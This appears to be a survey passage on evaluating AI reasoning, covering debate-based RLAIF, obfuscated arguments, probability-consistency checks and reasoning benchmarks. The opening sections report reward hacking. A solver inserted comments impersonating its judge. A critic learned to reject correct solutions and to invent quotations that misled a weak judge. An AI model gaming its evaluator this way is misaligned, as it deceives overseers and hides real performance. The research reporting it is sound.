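In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave the critic an incentive to mislead the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, as Zhou's small model did when its pass rate rose but its accuracy did not.

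A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved maths problems similar to those in AIME, an American school competition. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times without seeing the right answer. If it approved the solution six of the eight times, the solver's reward was 0.75. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted, and in this example the critic earned the remaining 0.25. The researchers used the right answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that based the reward on them.

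| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's feedback and the right answers. That estimate is rough because it rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the right answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

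The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't rely on stopping training at the right moment. Further training without a critic lowered accuracy while the judge's approval kept rising, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, it didn't learn to do this. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit it even faster.

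In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With these limits, the critic pointed out real gaps in solutions but also quibbled about the wording of the questions. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them.

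When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable but made no difference with the standard judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when a critic benefits from bluffing than they did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

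A critic can also identify the right answer but fail to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with known answers, it learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well but was much slower to learn how to lead the judge to the right verdict.

### Errors that nobody can find

A critic may know that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. If he knew only that her total was wrong, he would have to guess which half contained the mistake, and the debate might end on a number that Alice had right.

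In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, which they found when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error, though neither debater knew where it was. One way to do this is to support the false answer with a plausible claim that has about an even chance of being true, then defend that claim with more of the same kind. After many rounds, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but neither debater knows which.

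Suppose a consultant's case for raising the flood wall has 200 steps, all of which must be right, and exactly one is wrong. The judge has time to check ten steps at random, which gives a 5% chance of finding the error. A judge who initially thought the case was equally likely to be sound or flawed should lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to about 49% after finding ten correct steps. The critic can honestly say that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

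Some true conclusions need a long argument, so distrusting every long argument wouldn't solve this. Barnes and Christiano think a judge can still trust an argument that is short enough to check, or one that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. The case for the wall might fail only if 40 of its 200 steps were wrong, for example. If it did fail, checking ten steps at random would find an error about 90% of the time. A plan that several independent reasons support is therefore easier to judge than one that depends on a long chain of estimates.

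Theorists have made some progress. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a debate format from 2025 avoids the problem for questions that split into sufficiently stable smaller questions. The paper also proposes another format with worst-case guarantees. These are mathematical results, and it is unclear how many policy arguments split the way the 2025 format requires. The experiments on code, logic and maths weren't designed to test for obfuscated arguments, so they are weak evidence that critics can handle them.

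### Questions without known answers

In the experiments where critics helped most, a correct critic could often point to something the judge could check, such as a sentence in a story, an input that makes a program fail or a wrong step in a proof. Some points in arguments about the minimum wage can also be checked, such as figures quoted from studies, and a judge will probably benefit from a critic who corrects them. But if the critic objects that lost jobs matter more than higher pay, the judge has nothing to check. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

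Evaluators also need known answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge notices when the critic is wrong. They can measure both on similar questions with known answers, or on critiques that experts have rated, but they then have to assume that the results also apply to questions without known answers. Elasky and colleagues describe this assumption as a hypothesis that their experiments don't test.

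The assumption is riskier if the debaters have trained against the judge. Researchers could see accuracy fall while approval rose on maths problems, but on the minimum wage they would see only approval rise, as they would if the arguments were improving. For a single evaluation, the safest choice is probably one critique from an untrained critic that is free to agree, with a judge that checks the critic's claims and can reject both sides.

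A judge can reach the correct verdict and still have a distorted picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a debater can often win in several ways and choose among them to serve another purpose. For example, a debater who rightly recommends raising the flood wall could describe every cost of moving the houses but never mention what the wall will cost to maintain. The town would then make the right choice without being prepared to pay for the maintenance.

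## Consistency checks and questions with known answers

Evaluators can test some of a model's reasoning without judging its prose. They can ask the model for numbers instead of arguments and check whether the numbers are consistent with each other.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that a river will rise above five metres in the next ten years. In another conversation, it gives a probability of 0.45 that the river will rise above five metres and the flood wall will fail in the same period. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, so an evaluator who knows nothing about the river can still tell that at least one estimate is wrong.

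### The sure loss

Philosophers explain what is wrong with such estimates by turning them into bets. Suppose the model will buy or sell any bet that pays £1 if it wins, priced at the probability the model gives it. A trader buys the bet on A from the model for £0.30 and sells the model the bet on both for £0.45, and so starts £0.15 ahead.

| What happens | Trader receives for A | Trader pays out for both | Trader's total |
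|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't happen | £0 | £0 | +£0.15 |
| A happens without B | £1 | £0 | +£1.15 |
| A and B both happen | £1 | £1 | +£0.15 |

The trader always keeps at least £0.15. A set of bets like this, which one side is certain to lose, is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems which together show that a Dutch book against someone exists if and only if their probabilities break the basic rules of probability. The loss is hypothetical, because anyone can refuse to bet, but its size is a useful measure of how badly the estimates conflict.

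An evaluator can't tell from a conflict between two estimates which one is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong. The total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025 because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens, but that doesn't help someone who only needed the first.

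### ACCoRD

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies consistency checks to questions that have no accessible answer. For each item, separate runs of a model give probabilities or preferences. Either kind of response can be inconsistent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A.

Models wrote nearly 14,000 of these constraints, covering 18 types, and an automated pipeline screened them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567, about 4%, and only those count towards the published score. Checking by hand matters because a badly written constraint penalises a consistent model. For example, if one question is whether the wall will fail by 2036 and the other is whether it will ever fail and flood the town, the second probability can reasonably be higher because the second question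 has no deadline.

In August 2026, the best models were still far from perfectly consistent. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, nobody should trust its reasoning on them by default. That seems right, but little follows from it about a model that doesn't contradict itself.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, whereas there is no established truth about free will to compare with ACCoRD scores. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and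 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

They used ten consistency checks and measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee from the inconsistent forecasts. The table shows the correlation between violations on some of these checks and the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
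|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency predicted accuracy, but how well depended on the check. The conditional check was the best predictor, perhaps because passing it requires a model to work out how one event affects another. Stronger models may also be better at both consistency and forecasting. Errors on MMLU exam questions correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined checks, and there were too few forecasters to conclude much from the difference.

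Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger relationship among 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They asked each model 14 questions per stock, in separate sessions, about its return on the next trading day. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, a total of 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A trader who splits a total stake of 1 equally among the three bets is certain to make (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 ≈ 0.011.

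The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A trader would make 0.199 from a model that gave an event and its opposite a 70% chance each. The models' rankings on consistency and accuracy correlated at 0.91, though some models may have seen the period's stock prices in training, which could have affected their accuracy scores. The most consistent model was an open one from August 2025, so consistency on this task doesn't simply follow general ability.

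Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," increased the inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold. If a number like that pulls every estimate towards 70%, the estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A model can evidently reconcile estimates within the same prompt, so evaluators need to use separate prompts to test whether its estimates agree when it can't compare them.

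Making forecasts consistent doesn't reliably make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a model without special training removed every contradiction from GPT-5.1's forecasts and made their Brier score 4% worse.

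Yuan and colleagues did better by training a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This cut the contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the written reasoning. The reasoning probably contained evidence, missing from the numbers, about which of two conflicting forecasts to trust. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so the gain didn't come from consistency alone.

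### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and know nothing. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts could all be true together, so no trader can build a Dutch book against them, but anyone who bet on them would soon lose their money.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question does nearly as well. It passes seven of the ten checks under the rules that Paleka and colleagues list. For example, its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and it rates "A and B" no more likely than A. It fails the conditional check because its probability for A times its probability for B given A is 0.25, but it gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5. This may be another reason why the conditional check predicted accuracy better than most.

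Stock opinions cause the same problem on questions of policy. Suppose a model's stock opinion is that governments shouldn't regulate wages, and it gives every proposed minimum wage a 5% chance of helping low-paid workers, whatever the level and the local economy. Its answers will rarely conflict, because they don't depend on the details of the case. A model whose answers do depend on those details has more chances to contradict itself. The changed-facts test could catch the first model, because its estimate would stay at 5% when the facts changed.

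### Estimates, evidence and bets

Consistency checks can also compare a model's estimates before and after it receives new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a patient has a 20% chance of diabetes, the odds are 1 to 4. A test result three times as common among people with diabetes as among people without it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

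Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate the probability of a diagnosis from part of a patient's record, and again after seeing the rest. The second estimates differed widely from those that Bayes' rule implied from the models' other answers. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less accurately than either the Bayes' rule estimate or the model's first estimate.

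Following the rule would have helped those models, but it doesn't always help. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that models often did better on tasks with their own rough updates than with exact ones. If a model's beliefs about the world are wrong, reasoning faithfully from them can compound the error.

Pal and colleagues also asked models to bet on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and told them the market's odds. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own estimate favoured, though most could bet correctly on a fair coin. Some may have revised their estimates after seeing the market's odds, but moving part of the way towards the market should have made their bets smaller, not reversed them. A model's accuracy and calibration on the same questions were poor predictors of how consistently it bet. A model answering a strategy prompt may therefore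 give a sensible probability and then make a recommendation that doesn't follow from it.

### DTBench

Questions with known answers can catch a model that is consistently wrong. DTBench, the other small part of the index, has 407 scored multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. They are about situations where one agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do.

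The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put £1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you also to take an open box containing £1,000. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did:

- taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × £1,000,000 = £990,000 on average
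- taking both is worth 0.01 × £1,000,000 + £1,000 = £11,000 on average

It therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and both boxes together always contain £1,000 more than the closed box alone.

The scored questions in DTBench are about what each decision theory recommends, so they have definite answers. Another 130 questions are about which theory to follow, which is disputed, and don't count towards the score. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% of the scored questions right, and a second expert checked every answer.

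Claude Fable 5 got 98% on the test, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. This is strong evidence that these models can follow a complicated set-up and work out what it implies. A model that couldn't do this would be a poor guide to the subject however well it wrote, so the test is a useful minimum requirement, but it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Arguing about which theory is right takes other skills. Someone defending causal decision theory has to find the considerations that matter, weigh them and answer the strongest objection, whereas a multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers. LMCA, which includes critiques about decision theory, tests part of this ability, and the best models remain well below its estimated ceiling. The models might be better at judging arguments about decision theory than about politics, but Epoch AI reports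 a single LMCA score for all subjects. Scoring the decision theory critiques separately would show whether they are.

### Reconstructing a moral argument

A test can also have an answer key for the argument itself. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had a model restate each argument from three encyclopedia articles on moral theories as premises and a conclusion, and an expert removed the bad ones. Models then received the source passage with either the premises or the conclusion, and had to supply the missing part. A model judge compared their replies with the key.

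One argument concerns hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good in itself:

1. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed maximum pleasure but cut you off from reality.
2. It is not irrational to refuse.
3. Refusing is rational because friendship, knowledge and achievement have value of their own.

The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of value in itself.

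In July 2026, Kierans and colleagues reported that twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, which sounds poor. But the default prompt asked for every conclusion that the premises supported, and the key had only one. If a model lists three conclusions and one is right, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is

2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.50

A model could therefore find the right conclusion every time and still score 0.50. Models also lost marks for splitting a conclusion in two. When the conclusion in the answer key was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong, a reply that stated the two claims separately could score zero.

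The researchers then varied the prompt for five newer models:

| Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.51 on average |
| One improved prompt for all five models | 0.58 on average |
| Whichever prompt suited each model best | 0.65 to 0.68 |

The improved prompt described the scoring and, when the task was to find premises, gave their number. The last row overstates the effect of format, because the researchers chose each model's best prompt after seeing the results. The gain of 0.07 from one prompt is a fairer estimate, but it isn't due to format alone. Working out how many premises an argument needs is part of reconstructing it, so giving the model the number also makes the reasoning easier.

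Format also affected comparisons between models. When Kierans and colleagues asked for only the most likely conclusion, GPT-5.1's score rose to 0.667 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 0.200. An evaluator who used only that prompt would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was far better at moral reasoning. With the improved prompt, GPT-5.1 led by only about 0.09.

When models had to find an argument's conclusion, removing the source passage barely lowered their scores and often raised them. Kierans and colleagues think the models already knew these standard arguments. That is plausible, but the models could still see the premises, and in the hedonism example the conclusion follows from the first two, so a model could have worked it out without remembering the argument. Testing models on new arguments that appear in no encyclopedia would help distinguish recall from reasoning.

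The answer key is less certain than an exam's. One model wrote all the reference arguments, one person reviewed them, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human grader (kappa of 0.52). No people have taken the test, so nobody knows whether a philosopher would do better than 0.58.
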